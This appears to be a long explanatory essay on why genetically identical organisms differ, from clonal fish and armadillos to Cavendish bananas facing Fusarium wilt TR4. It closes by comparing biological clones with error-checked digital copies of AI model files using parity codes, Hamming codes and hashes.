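Experiments with mice suggest that the twins did not differ because they grew in different wombs. Plomin (2022) reports in *Nonshared environment* that twins from split embryos were as alike when they grew in separate foster mothers as when they shared one. But Gärtner's third component is the variation that known causes don't explain, so it also includes measurement error and unnoticed differences in surroundings. Its size varies, too. In some mouse colonies, litter mates are noticeably closer in weight than other members of the same strain. *The presence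 of bifurcations as a 'third component of individual differences'* (2012), a commentary on Gärtner's work, accepts that some variation is inevitable because no experiment can be completely controlled. It treats the amount of variation as more interesting, especially since Gärtner had tried to change it by altering how much the animals' genes and surroundings varied.

Studies of insect brains help explain how such differences arise. Leao and colleagues describe 1970s research on grasshoppers that reproduce without mating, and on the nerve cells that serve their three small extra eyes. The number of large cells, normally 17, depended strongly on the genome, and some clones consistently had more or fewer. But the positions of the cells varied by several hundred micrometres between genetically identical animals, while the fibres leading from them varied by only about 20 micrometres. So genes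 control some parts of a brain much more tightly than others.

In fruit flies, chance in the wiring also affects behaviour. Cells called dorsal cluster neurons each connect at random to one of two brain regions. One study of genetically matched flies found between 22 and 68 of these cells per fly, of which between 6 and 23 reached a region called the medulla. How well a fly steered towards an object depended on how much this wiring differed between the left and right sides of its brain, and each fly's performance was stable over time.

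### Individuality in a clonal fish

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, lets researchers closely control both genes and upbringing. All Amazon mollies are female, and each needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young are clones of her. They need no parental care, so an experimenter can put each one in its own tank on the day it is born.

Experiments on these fish report repeatability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from lasting differences between individuals and not from changes within each one. In symbols:

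repeatability = V(between) ÷ (V(between) + V(within))

V(between) is the variance among the individuals' long-run averages, and V(within) is the variance of each individual around its average. Suppose the distances fish usually swim have a variance of 3, and each fish's distance varies from day to day with a variance of 7. Repeatability is 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 0.3. Testing each fish four times and averaging the results reduces the day-to-day variance to 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, so lasting differences make up 3 ÷ 4.75, or 63 per cent, of the variation among the averages. In the earlier comparison of two populations that each fall for a trick one time in ten, repeatability is 1 if the same tenth always falls for it and 0 if every individual has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling for it on each attempt.

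In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) took 12 newborn mollies from each of eight broods born to sisters and divided each set of 12 equally among three treatments. Some fish lived in separate compartments from birth. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four and were then separated. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in an unfamiliar round tank four times, and software measured how far it went in five minutes. Two of the 96 fish died before testing, leaving treatment groups of 31, 31 and 32.

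Repeatability was about 0.3, and company early in life did not detectably change it. The total variation was similar to what the researchers had seen in the Atlantic molly, a related species that reproduces sexually. For this trait at least, having the same genome did not make the fish noticeably more uniform.

The fish might have become different at any point in those seven weeks, so *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022) followed 26 mollies from birth. Cameras photographed each fish in its own tank every three seconds for 11 hours a day over 70 days, taking almost a million pictures per fish. On the first day, the repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already 0.65, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.48 to 0.80. This is higher than the 2017 figure, probably in part because a fish's typical speed over an hour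 in a familiar tank fluctuates less than the distance it covers in one short test somewhere new.

Fish that swam faster in their first week tended to be faster in their tenth, and the gaps between individuals widened with age. The researchers could not explain these differences by the fish's mothers, body size or growth. Differences this early suggest causes before birth, such as developmental noise or unequal food reserves in the eggs. However, Laskowski and colleagues acknowledge that the fish may have had different experiences in the few hours before they reached their tanks. Small differences could then reinforce themselves, for example if a fish that happened to find food while exploring went on to explore more.

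Swimming speed might matter little to a fish's success, so Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, measured reproduction. They raised 34 mollies for 280 days and counted 2,522 young in 152 broods. Repeatability was 0.396 for the size of the young and 0.177 for the number in a brood, so most of the variation in brood size was between successive broods of the same fish. Even so, a fish that regularly has slightly larger broods ends up with many more young.

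Fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger young. Early activity had no such link to later reproduction. Each female shared her tank and food with a male while breeding, and the males could have affected the results, but the findings held when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that clones raised alike differ in lasting ways. They do not identify the cause, and they cannot rule out a contribution from the few mutations that separate even close relatives in a clone.

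### Armadillo quadruplets and noise inside cells

The nine-banded armadillo is a natural version of Gärtner's twin experiment. Its fertilised egg always splits into four embryos soon after settling in the womb, and the four have separate umbilical cords but share one placenta. Leao and colleagues point out that comparing quadruplets with one another shows how much animals with the same inherited genes vary, while comparing different sets adds the effects of genes and mothers. Researchers could also place some of a litter with foster mothers to measure the effect of upbringing.

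Eleanor Storrs pioneered measuring the differences between armadillo quadruplets. Leao and colleagues propose extending this work to the brain, because nobody yet knows how much the numbers and connections of nerve cells vary among genetically identical mammals. For now, the detailed evidence on chance in brain wiring comes mainly from insects.

In mammals, X-chromosome inactivation is one known source of chance differences between identical sisters. Early in a female's development, each cell shuts down one of its two X chromosomes at random. The cell's descendants keep the same one shut down, partly by methylating it. Identical sisters can therefore use the same two X chromosomes in different proportions or in different parts of the body.

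Chance also affects how much of each protein a cell makes. *Cis-Regulatory Logic Produces Gene-Expression Noise Describing Phenotypic Heterogeneity in Bacteria* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews how this makes bacteria of a single strain behave differently under the same conditions. Many genes become active when a particular protein, drifting through the cell, collides with the gene's control region and sticks to it, later coming off. The cell therefore makes RNA copies of the gene in bursts, separated by pauses of varying length, and each RNA molecule yields several proteins before it breaks down.

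The resulting variation is largest relative to the average when a cell contains few copies of a protein. If proteins appeared and disappeared one at a time at random, the standard deviation of the number in a cell would be the square root of the average. A protein with an average of 100 copies would vary by about 10, or 10 per cent, and one with an average of 4 by about 2, or 50 per cent. Bursts increase the variation. In the standard mathematical model, the variance is the average multiplied by (1 + b), where b is the average number of proteins made from each RNA molecule. With an average of 100 proteins and b equal to 9, the variance is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32.

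Biologists call this randomness in how a single gene works intrinsic noise. Extrinsic noise is fluctuation that affects many genes in a cell together, as when one bacterium has more protein-making machinery than its neighbour. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, intrinsic noise matters most for proteins with fewer than about ten copies per cell, and extrinsic noise matters most for more abundant ones. Genes the bacterium needs to survive tend to have control regions that keep noise low.

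### Antibodies assembled at random

In vertebrates, some white blood cells also shuffle their own DNA. These include B cells, which make antibodies, proteins that stick to particular shapes such as part of a virus's coat. An animal inherits sets of interchangeable segments rather than complete antibody genes, and each developing B cell joins segments from these sets at random. An antibody consists of two types of protein chain, heavy and light. For the heavy chain, a person has about 40 usable segments of type V, 23 of type D and 6 of type J, which gives 40 × 23 × 6, or 5,520, combinations. The light chain has about 320 combinations, so pairing the two gives roughly 1.8 million possible antibodies.

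The joints between segments add much more variety. Before joining two segments, enzymes trim a random number of letters from their ends and often insert random new ones, so two B cells that use the same segments will usually still make different antibodies. The process is wasteful, because cells read genes three letters at a time and about two in three joints shift the reading out of step. But it makes the number of possible antibodies far larger than the number of B cells in any animal's body. T cells, which kill infected cells and help direct the immune response, build their surface receptors in the same way.

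Two mice of the same inbred strain, or a pair of human identical twins, therefore have largely different sets of antibodies and T-cell receptors, although some easily formed ones recur in many individuals. Infections make the sets diverge further. When a B cell meets something its antibody fits, it multiplies, and the antibody genes of its descendants mutate. The descendants whose antibodies bind most strongly tend to survive, and some become memory cells, which can last for decades. So two genetically identical animals may recover from the same virus with different antibodies against it.

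Members of an animal clone still share parts of the immune system that involve no shuffling. A T cell can recognise a virus only when an infected cell displays fragments of the virus's proteins on carrier molecules at its surface. The genes for these molecules are inherited without shuffling, so all members of a clone have the same ones. If the carriers cannot hold a particular fragment, no member's T cells will detect it, however much their receptors differ. Plants have neither B cells nor T cells, so plant clones such as aspens and bananas lack the variation that receptor shuffling produces.

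### Which differences fade, last or pass to offspring

Differences in the amounts of proteins usually fade fastest. When a bacterium with an unusually large amount of a protein divides, each daughter gets about half, and the excess disappears over a few generations. The difference can persist if the protein helps keep its own gene active, because the gene then tends to stay on in some cells and off in others. In an embryo, a brief fluctuation can have a permanent effect if it occurs before a cell's role or connections are settled.

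Differences in brain wiring and antibody genes can last for life, but offspring do not inherit them. The fly researchers bred from flies with extreme scores on the steering test, and the offspring still showed the full range of scores in every generation. B cells and T cells rearrange their own DNA, but the DNA in eggs and sperm stays unchanged. Young mammals receive some finished antibodies from their mothers, but these disappear within weeks or months, and each animal must make its own. Mammals also erase most methylation in the early embryo, so a daughter's cells each shut down one X chromosome at random again. The mollies' behavioural differences lasted at least ten weeks. It is not known whether mollies that have unusually large young pass this tendency on to them, and Scherer and colleagues suggest testing it.

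Some differences between genetically identical individuals come and go, even in adults. Davey Smith describes research on twins' body mass index at ages 20, 48, 57 and 63. The influences that twins did not share at one age were largely unrelated to those at the other ages. A large unexplained difference between two members of a clone may therefore not last.

Plants are more likely than mammals to pass on epigenetic differences. Between 91 and 99.998 per cent of the methylated regions in thale cress are stable from one generation to the next, according to studies cited by Hofmeister and colleagues. They also describe a tomato whose fruit fails to ripen because of a change in methylation. It reverts to normal only about once in 1,000 generations. Ramets can inherit such marks without seed. But the reversion rate varies greatly between cases. *The role of chromatin modifications in somatic embryogenesis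 in plants* reports that the mantled trait in oil palm can pass to offspring and can also disappear over time.

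## Whether differences within a clone protect it from parasites

Bananas provide the best evidence on whether differences within a clone protect it from parasites, because growers have planted one clone across the tropics and a soil fungus has been killing it for nearly sixty years.

### One clone and one fungus

Cavendish bananas are a group of cultivated varieties, or cultivars, that includes Grand Naine, Williams and Taiwan's Pei-Chiao. The group makes up about half of world banana production and more than 90 per cent of exports, according to *Banana threat* (Lee, 2026), a feature for Taiwan's Central News Agency. Cavendish plants have three copies of each chromosome, which leaves them sterile and seedless, so growers multiply them by tissue culture or from suckers, the shoots that come up around the base of a plant. Botanists regard the group as one clone, whose cultivars differ because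 of somatic mutations that growers noticed and kept.

Tropical race 4 (TR4) is a strain of the fungus that causes Fusarium wilt, or Panama disease. It enters a banana plant through the roots and grows into the vessels that carry water. The oldest leaves yellow and wilt first, then the younger ones. Rebouças, Rocha and colleagues (2021) note in *Pre-selection of banana somaclones resistant to Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense* that the fungus forms tough spores that can survive in the soil for decades.

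An earlier strain, race 1, had already ruined the export trade in another banana clone, Gros Michel. Hou, Tsai and colleagues (2022) recount in *Cultivar-specific markers, mutations, and chimerisim of Cavendish banana somaclonal variants* that Cavendish took over in the 1950s because it resisted race 1. TR4 then overcame Cavendish, and no fungicide controls this strain effectively. In 2020 researchers also reported two samples of race 1 that can infect Cavendish.

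Almost all Cavendish plants are susceptible to TR4. In the Philippines, where the crop covers more than 80,000 hectares, the fungus had infested more than 6,000 hectares by 2013 and growers had abandoned 3,000. Molina, Corcolon and colleagues planted Grand Naine and Williams on infested farms there, and up to 100 per cent of the plants fell ill (*Cavendish banana selected from tissue culture somaclonal variation*). Taiwan found its first cases in 1967, and a researcher at its banana institute told Lee that more than 80 per cent of the island's banana farms are still infected. At first, farmers helped spread the fungus by replanting buds from sick plants.

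By March 2026 TR4 had reached 23 countries, according to *Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas* (Rouard, Blomme and colleagues, 2026). Most are in South and Southeast Asia, but the fungus is also in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania and Latin America, where Colombia reported it in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023. Ecuador, the largest banana exporter, found a suspected outbreak on a seven-hectare farm in September 2025, and laboratory tests confirmed it that December (European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed*, 2026). Espinoza Gutiérrez (2026), in *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, reported another case in the same province in July.

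EPPO has since reported the fungus in two more countries, Nepal in June 2026 and Bangladesh in August, in separate notices both titled *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense tropical race 4* (2026). That brings the total to 25, unless Rouard and colleagues had already counted either country. Costa Rican authorities say their country is still free of TR4. They spent two weeks that autumn rehearsing their response on plantations near the Caribbean coast, according to Infobae's *Costa Rica pone a prueba su respuesta ante un hongo que amenaza* (2026).

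### Searching for resistant plants in Taiwan

The Taiwan Banana Research Institute looked for resistant Cavendish plants by growing them in soil that would kill nearly all of them. Its staff raised plantlets of Pei-Chiao by tissue culture, which causes more mutations than ordinary growth does. According to ProMusa's *Taiwan Banana Research Institute (TBRI)*, the first large trial, in 1984, put about 20,000 plantlets on one hectare where each gram of soil held between 300 and 1,000 living particles of the fungus. The institute selected six clones from the survivors, or 3 in every 10,000 plantlets. Later screening found two or three per 10,000. Hwang and Ko (2004) describe the resulting cultivars in *Cavendish Banana Cultivars Resistant to Fusarium Wilt Acquired through Somaclonal Variation*.

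A plant can stay healthy in an infested field without being resistant if the fungus misses its roots. If a tenth of the 20,000 plantlets had escaped this way, the field would have held about 2,000 healthy plants, only six of them worth keeping. Replanting separates the resistant plants from the lucky ones, because luck does not pass to a plant's offspring. With the same one-in-ten chance of escape each time, the 2,000 lucky lines would fall to about 200 after the next trial, 20 after the second and two after the third, while a truly resistant line would survive every trial.

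The institute's later procedure follows this logic. Tang, in *Somaclonal variation*, describes how the breeders exposed large numbers of young potted plants to the fungus, multiplied the apparent survivors by tissue culture and tested the copies again, first as clones and then in trials against other varieties. Resistance that persists through these rounds must have a cause that is passed on through ordinary cell division.

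A Taiwanese farmer also found a resistant variety by chance when he noticed healthy plants among sick ones. He traced them to a single sucker he had got from a neighbour. The institute confirmed the resistance and registered the variety as Formosana in 2002.

The early resistant plants had faults that made them hard to sell. Tai-Chiao No. 1, which the institute released in 1992, grew tall and blew over easily. Tang and Hwang (1998), in *Selection and asexual inheritance of a dwarf variant of Cavendish banana*, found a resistant plant among its offspring that was about 62 centimetres shorter. It stayed short through four clonal generations, although 3 per cent of the plants raised from it by tissue culture grew tall again. That plant became Tai-Chiao No. 3, and a variant of No. 3 became Tai-Chiao No. 5 in 2007. Breeders thus selected three times in a row from differences that arose within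 one clone, keeping some resistance each time while improving other traits.

How resistant these cultivars appear depends on what they are compared with. *Selection of a new somaclone cultivar 'Tai-Chiao No. 5'* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2011) reports a seven-year trial of No. 5 beside Pei-Chiao in one infested plot. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the No. 5 plants fell ill, against 10 to 50 per cent of the Pei-Chiao, so No. 5 roughly halved the disease but did not prevent it. Lee's news feature describes No. 5 as 80 per cent resistant, but if that means that 80 per cent of the plants stay healthy, the susceptible Pei-Chiao would have scored between 50 and 90 per cent in the same plot.

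The gap was larger in the Philippine trials, where Molina and colleagues tested five of the Taiwanese variants on infested farms. At most 20 per cent of the variant plants fell ill, compared with up to 100 per cent of the standard cultivars. Formosana and one other variant stayed resistant through four further crops grown from the same roots. Growers have planted more than 10 million Formosana seedlings on over 5,000 hectares since 2014. Rouard and colleagues nevertheless class the Taiwanese variants as only partly resistant, meaning that some plants fall ill, or as tolerant, meaning that infected plants keep growing.

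A plant that tolerates a fungus can survive without hindering it. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, describes a field where 27 per cent of the tissue-cultured plants of one banana clone, a Pisang Rastali, were still alive after more than three years, while Fusarium wilt had killed every other clone planted at the same time. When researchers cut the survivors open, they found signs of the disease at the base of the stem. Such plants may go on feeding the fungus in the soil.

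Other breeders have had less success, and a clone may contain no useful variant when a parasite arrives. Rebouças and colleagues raised variants of two bananas grown in Brazil, Grand Naine and Silk. They exposed the cultures to a toxin that the fungus makes, then planted the survivors in soil containing subtropical race 4, a milder relative of TR4 that harms Cavendish mainly when cold or drought has weakened it. Two variants of Grand Naine resisted the disease, but every variant of Silk fell ill, even though some had survived the toxin. In Costa Rica, a project led by the country's National University is using gamma radiation to produce more mutations than tissue culture does.

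### What the resistant plants had lost

Hou and colleagues looked for the genetic difference by sequencing RNA, the working copies cells make of their active genes. They compared Pei-Chiao with its resistant descendants Tai-Chiao No. 5, Tai-Chiao No. 7 and Formosana. They used several samples of each cultivar so they could exclude changes found in only one plantlet.

At many places on a Cavendish chromosome, two of the three copies have one DNA letter and the third has another, so about a third of the RNA reads show the odd letter. That share falls to zero if a plant loses the copy with the odd letter, and rises to half if it loses one of the other two. Researchers can therefore detect a missing segment by finding a run of neighbouring places where the share has shifted in one of these ways.

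Formosana had such a run on chromosome 5. Of the 594 places where it differed from Pei-Chiao, 492 lay within a stretch of 1.82 million bases that holds 213 genes, and the pattern indicated that Formosana had lost one of its three copies of that stretch. Tai-Chiao No. 5 had lost one copy of a much smaller segment of chromosome 4, about 26,000 bases long with six genes. These deletions are larger than the single-letter mutations that researchers counted in aspens and eelgrass. One deletion can affect hundreds of genes, so a count of altered letters may understate how differently two members of a clone behave.

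Tai-Chiao No. 7 was a mosaic. Its two RNA samples had lost different parts of chromosome 5, and when the researchers tested the roots of 54 plantlets, 50 had one pattern of loss and four had the other. In three mature plants, the roots and rhizomes (underground stems) had all lost one copy at the sites tested, but most of the leaves and stems still contained some cells with all three copies. Most likely, the mutation spread throughout an inner layer of the growing tip, from which roots develop, and left the outer layer unchanged. If losing that segment does confer resistance, the mutation is in the tissue where the plant needs protection, because the fungus enters through the roots. Hou and colleagues do not know whether plants with the rarer pattern are also resistant.

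The segment missing from Formosana overlaps one of those missing from most Tai-Chiao No. 7 plants. The overlap was a promising place to look for the cause of resistance, but the 2022 comparison could not show that either loss was responsible. Formosana also differed from Pei-Chiao at about a hundred places outside the segment. Resistance could instead have come from changes in methylation, or from mutations that RNA sequencing could not detect because the genes were inactive in the samples.

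Academia Sinica's *The Taiwan Banana Genome Studies Reveal Breeding Solutions to Combat Fusarium Wilt* (2025) summarises later work by the same laboratory that strengthened the case. Several resistant lines had large deletions that left them with fewer copies of the genes for certain calcium pumps that restrain the plant's immune response. When the researchers reduced the activity of these genes in the susceptible Pei-Chiao, its immune response grew stronger and it resisted the fungus significantly better.

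The findings make it plausible that a deletion leads to resistance. However, the experiment lowered the activity of particular genes rather than removing a segment of chromosome. Losing one of three copies would probably reduce a gene's activity by about a third, and the silencing may have reduced it by more. These genes are now the leading candidates, but no deletion has yet been shown to cause the resistance of the cultivar that carries it.

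### How mixtures of different genotypes fare

Resistance to TR4 is far more common among different banana clones than within Cavendish. Rouard and colleagues gathered the results of eleven studies that had tested 170 bananas from an international gene bank, and chose 37 that at least one study had rated resistant. That is about one in five, compared with two or three in 10,000 for Cavendish in Taiwan. The gene bank's rate is somewhat inflated, because researchers tend to test plants they have reason to think promising, and some of the 37 fell ill in other trials. But these biases are much too small to explain a difference of several hundredfold.

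Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, asked whether more genetically varied populations suffer less from parasites. They pooled 67 measurements from 23 studies of hosts other than crops. Overall, parasites did worse in the more varied populations. This held whether or not the hosts reproduced sexually, and whether the parasites infected few or many host species. The effect was clear for microparasites, such as viruses and bacteria, but not for larger parasites, such as worms. Its size differed between laboratory and field studies.

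Most of the variety in the meta-analysis came from separate genotypes, which differ at far more places in the genome than two ramets do. The meta-analysis is therefore useful here mainly as an example of how to test for protection. To show that variation within a clone protects it, an experiment should expose a varied population and a uniform one to the same parasite and compare how well the parasite does in each. The Taiwanese trials compared one cultivar with another and never measured whether a mixture of Cavendish variants slowed the fungus.

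### Branches and seedlings that share a genome

*Mosaic resistance in plants* (Edwards, Wanjura and colleagues, 1990) describes some eucalyptus trees in Australia that keep the leaves on one branch while beetles strip the rest, even though every branch has grown from the same seed. Leaf-eating beetles are not strictly parasites, but they pose a similar problem for a tree.

Padovan, Keszei and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in gene expression within a striking phenotypic mosaic Eucalyptus tree*, compared resistant and susceptible leaves from one such tree. Gene activity differed between the two sets of leaves about as much as it normally does between a plant's roots and leaves. But they found only ten differing letters in the DNA sequence of those genes. Several were in genes that regulate others, so one mutation might have changed the whole chemical defence of the branch. The study did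 not establish which of these differences, if any, was responsible.

The resistant branch can keep making sugar and share it with the trunk and roots, which may help the tree survive a bad year. Separate plants in a field can't share food this way, but ramets still joined by their roots might. The beetles lose only one branch's worth of food, however, and nothing in these studies suggests that the branch reduces their numbers or protects the leaves next to it.

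In *Epigenetic diversity increases the productivity and stability of plant populations*, Latzel, Allan and colleagues (2013) came closer to the comparison that Ekroth and colleagues use. They studied lines of thale cress with almost the same DNA but different patterns of methylation. Other researchers had made these lines by crossing an ordinary plant with a mutant that cannot maintain its methylation, then breeding the offspring until each line had its own stable mixture of methylated and unmethylated regions. Latzel and colleagues grew some populations from a single line and others from a mixture of lines. They grew some with a competing weed and infected some with a bacterium that attacks leaves.

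The mixed populations produced up to 40 per cent more plant matter than the uniform ones. The advantage was greatest where plants faced both the weed and the bacterium. Latzel and colleagues attributed part of it to complementarity, meaning that different lines may have drawn on somewhat different resources and so competed less.

The result shows that epigenetic variety can benefit a population with essentially one genome. The main measure was growth, however, so the result does not show that the bacterium spread less. A mixture could outgrow a uniform stand even if just as many of its plants were infected. The lines also varied much more than wild ramets probably do. Their mutant parent had lost much of its methylation, whereas the branches of the Oregon cottonwood differed little in theirs.

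### Bacteria with one genome and many viruses

Bacteria divide so quickly that researchers can expose a whole clone to a parasite and see the result within days. Their parasites include phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In any large population of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a few cells almost stop growing for a while, although they have the same genes as the rest. These cells, called persisters, survive antibiotics that kill growing cells. In *Nongenetic individuality in the host-phage interaction*, Pearl, Gabay and colleagues (2008) investigated whether persisters also survive a phage called lambda.

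Lambda can enter a bacterium from outside, copy itself and burst the cell. It can also insert its DNA into the bacterium's genome and lie dormant until damage to the cell activates it and it kills its host. Pearl and colleagues fitted the phage's genes with a fluorescent marker and filmed single cells. Being a persister protected a cell from the reawakening of a dormant phage it already carried, but not from a phage that infected it from outside. That phage entered the slow cell and its genes stayed mostly inactive until the cell began to grow again, when the infection resumed and killed it.

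Dormant cells therefore did differ in the machinery the phage uses, but against the second kind of attack, dormancy did not last long enough to do more than delay death. The study's mathematical models suggest that such variation can still alter the course of an epidemic across the population, because it changes how many cells a phage can kill at any one time. The evidence about spread comes only from these models, since the films show what happened to individual cells.

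The clearest case of a clone stopping a parasite comes from *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* (van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues, 2016). Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR. When such a bacterium survives a phage, it can store a short piece of the phage's DNA in its own genome, then use that piece to recognise and cut the DNA of any matching phage. Because the piece is in the genome, the bacterium's descendants inherit it, unlike a mammal's antibodies.

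Bacteria can store many different pieces of a phage's DNA, so those of a single strain usually end up with different memories of the same phage. Each memory works well on its own, but a phage can escape it by mutating the matching stretch of DNA. Van Houte and colleagues made populations of one strain with between 1 and 48 different memories, then added the phage. The phage could evolve a way past the bacteria's defence and persist in populations with little variety, but it died out quickly in the varied ones.

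Every bacterium in these experiments started out resistant, so the variety mattered only when the phage mutated. Suppose a mutant phage escapes one of the 48 memories, and each infection would lead to 30 more if every bacterium were vulnerable to it. If all the bacteria share that one memory, each infection does lead to 30 more. In an even mixture, the mutant can infect only one bacterium in 48, so each infection leads to 30 ÷ 48, or about 0.6, and the mutant dies out. A phage that escaped two memories would cause twice as many infections, but it would need two particular mutations. If each occurred in one phage in a million, both would occur together in about one in a trillion.

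### When variation ends an epidemic

The same arithmetic explains why the banana variants did so little to protect the crop around them. Let R be the number of new infections that one infected plant causes when every plant is susceptible, and let s be the share of plants that the parasite can infect. If susceptible and resistant plants are mixed, each infection causes R × s new ones. The epidemic shrinks when that product is below 1, which requires the resistant share to exceed 1 − 1/R. That is more than half of the plants when R is 2 and more than nine-tenths when R is 10.

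In a newly planted Cavendish field with two or three resistant plants per 10,000, s is at least 0.9997, and the fungus spreads almost exactly as it would in a uniform field. Lee, Su and colleagues' figures for plantlets and area imply about 2,000 plants per hectare, so the field would have roughly one resistant plant per two hectares. A plantation grown from suckers would probably have fewer, because suckers mutate less than cultured plantlets.

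R is also hard to reduce for a fungus that survives in the soil for decades, because one sick plant can infect crops planted years later. Even planting a whole field with a partly resistant cultivar may not stop an epidemic. If Tai-Chiao No. 5 halves the number of new infections as well as the number of sick plants, it stops the epidemic only where R was initially below 2. Taiwan has grown resistant cultivars since 1992, but most of its farms are still infected.

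Variation within a clone thus stops an epidemic when resistant members are already common, or when each new form of the parasite can infect only a small part of the clone. The protection must also last longer than the parasite can survive without a host it can infect. The bacteria with different immune memories met these conditions. Cavendish bananas did not, and although some plants survived because of their differences, the fungus destroyed the rest of the field.

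Survivors can still save a clone if something multiplies them. If one banana plant doubled its numbers every year, it would take 11 years to refill a hectare, but people can multiply it faster. Tseng (2026), in *Three-Foot Banana*, reports that the Taiwanese institute can raise up to 2.5 million plantlets a year, and that Taiwan has supplied resistant planting material, including Formosana, to Guatemala and Belize since 2022.

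Replanting from a survivor makes the crop more resistant and, at first, more uniform. Every Formosana plant descends from the one sucker that the Taiwanese farmer traced, and the 5,000 hectares of it that Molina and colleagues describe contain far less variety than the infested fields where breeders found its relatives. If a strain of the fungus overcame Formosana's resistance, millions of plants would be vulnerable to it, as Cavendish was to TR4 and Gros Michel was to race 1.

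## How digital copying preserves every bit

Tissue culture can turn one banana plant into thousands, but a few plantlets usually differ from the parent. A computer, by contrast, copies an AI template by reading its 0s and 1s, called bits, and writing them somewhere else, and it can then check whether the copy matches the original. The template consists mainly of numbers called parameters, each stored as a string of bits.

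Bits sometimes change in storage or transmission. A particle from space can flip a bit in a memory chip, and a noisy cable can garble a file sent between machines. Engineers deal with this by adding extra bits that have to agree with the data.

### Finding and repairing a wrong bit

The simplest error check adds a parity bit, which the computer chooses so that the total number of 1s in a group is even. The group 1011 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If any one of the five bits later flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the computer can detect the error. It cannot identify which bit is wrong, or detect an error if two bits flip.

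Several overlapping parity checks can also locate the error. In 1950 Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories, frustrated with an unreliable punched-card reader, introduced a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit block, and each makes the number of 1s even across four positions:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
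- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

With the data 1011, the block looks like this before and after an error in position 6:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| As stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

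When the computer reads the damaged block, the positions under check bit 1 still contain an even number of 1s. Those under check bit 2 contain three, and those under check bit 4 contain one, so both checks fail. The computer adds the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4, to get 6, the position of the wrong bit, and flips that bit back. The sum always gives the position of a single error because each position belongs to a different combination of checks.

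This code cannot correct two errors in one block. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the computer wrongly changes position 1 and reads the data as 1000. An eighth bit, which records the parity of the whole block, prevents this miscorrection. Two flips leave the total number of 1s even, but at least one of the three checks fails, so the computer can report an error that it cannot repair. Server memory commonly uses a larger version of the same code, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

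### Comparing a copy with the master

Error-correcting codes protect small blocks, and a burst of errors can overwhelm them, so people who distribute large files also check each file as a whole. One method is a checksum. The sender adds up all the numbers in the file and sends the total with it, and the receiver adds them up again and compares the totals. A plain sum misses errors that cancel out, such as two numbers that have swapped places.

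A cryptographic hash detects those errors too. It is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, 256 of them in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. A developer computes and publishes the hash of the original template, the master, and anyone with a copy can compute the copy's hash and compare the two. Nobody knows how to construct a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. The published hash has to come from a source the recipient trusts, because if an intruder replaced both the file and the hash, the false file would pass the check.

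Suppose a template has 10¹² parameters of 8 bits each, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and that unchecked copying gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration. Each copy then contains 8 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.008 errors on average, so about one copy in 125 has an error, and a billion copies would include about 8 million faulty ones. Recipients compare each copy's 256-bit hash with the master's, delete any copy that fails, and fetch another. A faulty copy passes only if its hash happens to equal the master's, which has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷, so the expected number of faulty copies that pass is about 7 × 10⁻⁷¹.

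Even unchecked copying errors would do little to protect such a population. If every faulty copy were immune to an exploit, the exploit would still work on the other 99.2 per cent.

### Why errors build up in a clone but not in copied files

If people made each copy from the previous one and never checked it, errors would accumulate. At the same illustrative rate, a file that had passed through 1,000 rounds of copying would have eight wrong bits on average, and every later copy would inherit them. Checking each copy against a hash prevents this. The hash takes up only 32 bytes, so it can accompany every copy, and anyone can check the thousandth copy against the master's hash even if the master no longer exists. The hash cannot repair a damaged file, so somebody must still have an intact copy.

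Plant cells check their copying too, but only against the previous generation. Repair enzymes correct a mismatched letter on the new DNA strand by referring to the old one. If they miss an error, the next division produces a helix in which both strands carry the wrong letter. Because the strands now match, the cell has no record of the founder's letter. The researchers who sequenced Pando had no master copy either, so they had to infer the founding seed's genome from the living trees.

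Checking every copy against a master also eliminates useful changes. If Taiwan's banana breeders had rejected every plantlet that differed from Pei-Chiao, they would have thrown out the resistant ones too. A hash check confirms only that a copy matches the master, so every copy that passes shares any weakness in the master.

### When a processor miscalculates

A file can remain intact while the machine running it makes mistakes. Error-correcting codes commonly protect storage and memory, but many arithmetic circuits have no such protection. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a processor produces a wrong answer without warning.

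In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues describe how files went missing from a database at Facebook, now Meta. The engineers traced the losses to one core, or computing unit, of a processor in one machine. When a program computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, the core always returned 0 instead of 156, though it handled 1.1⁵² correctly. Because the result was 0, the program treated the file as empty and never wrote it out. Tests on hundreds of thousands of the company's machines found hundreds of defective processors.

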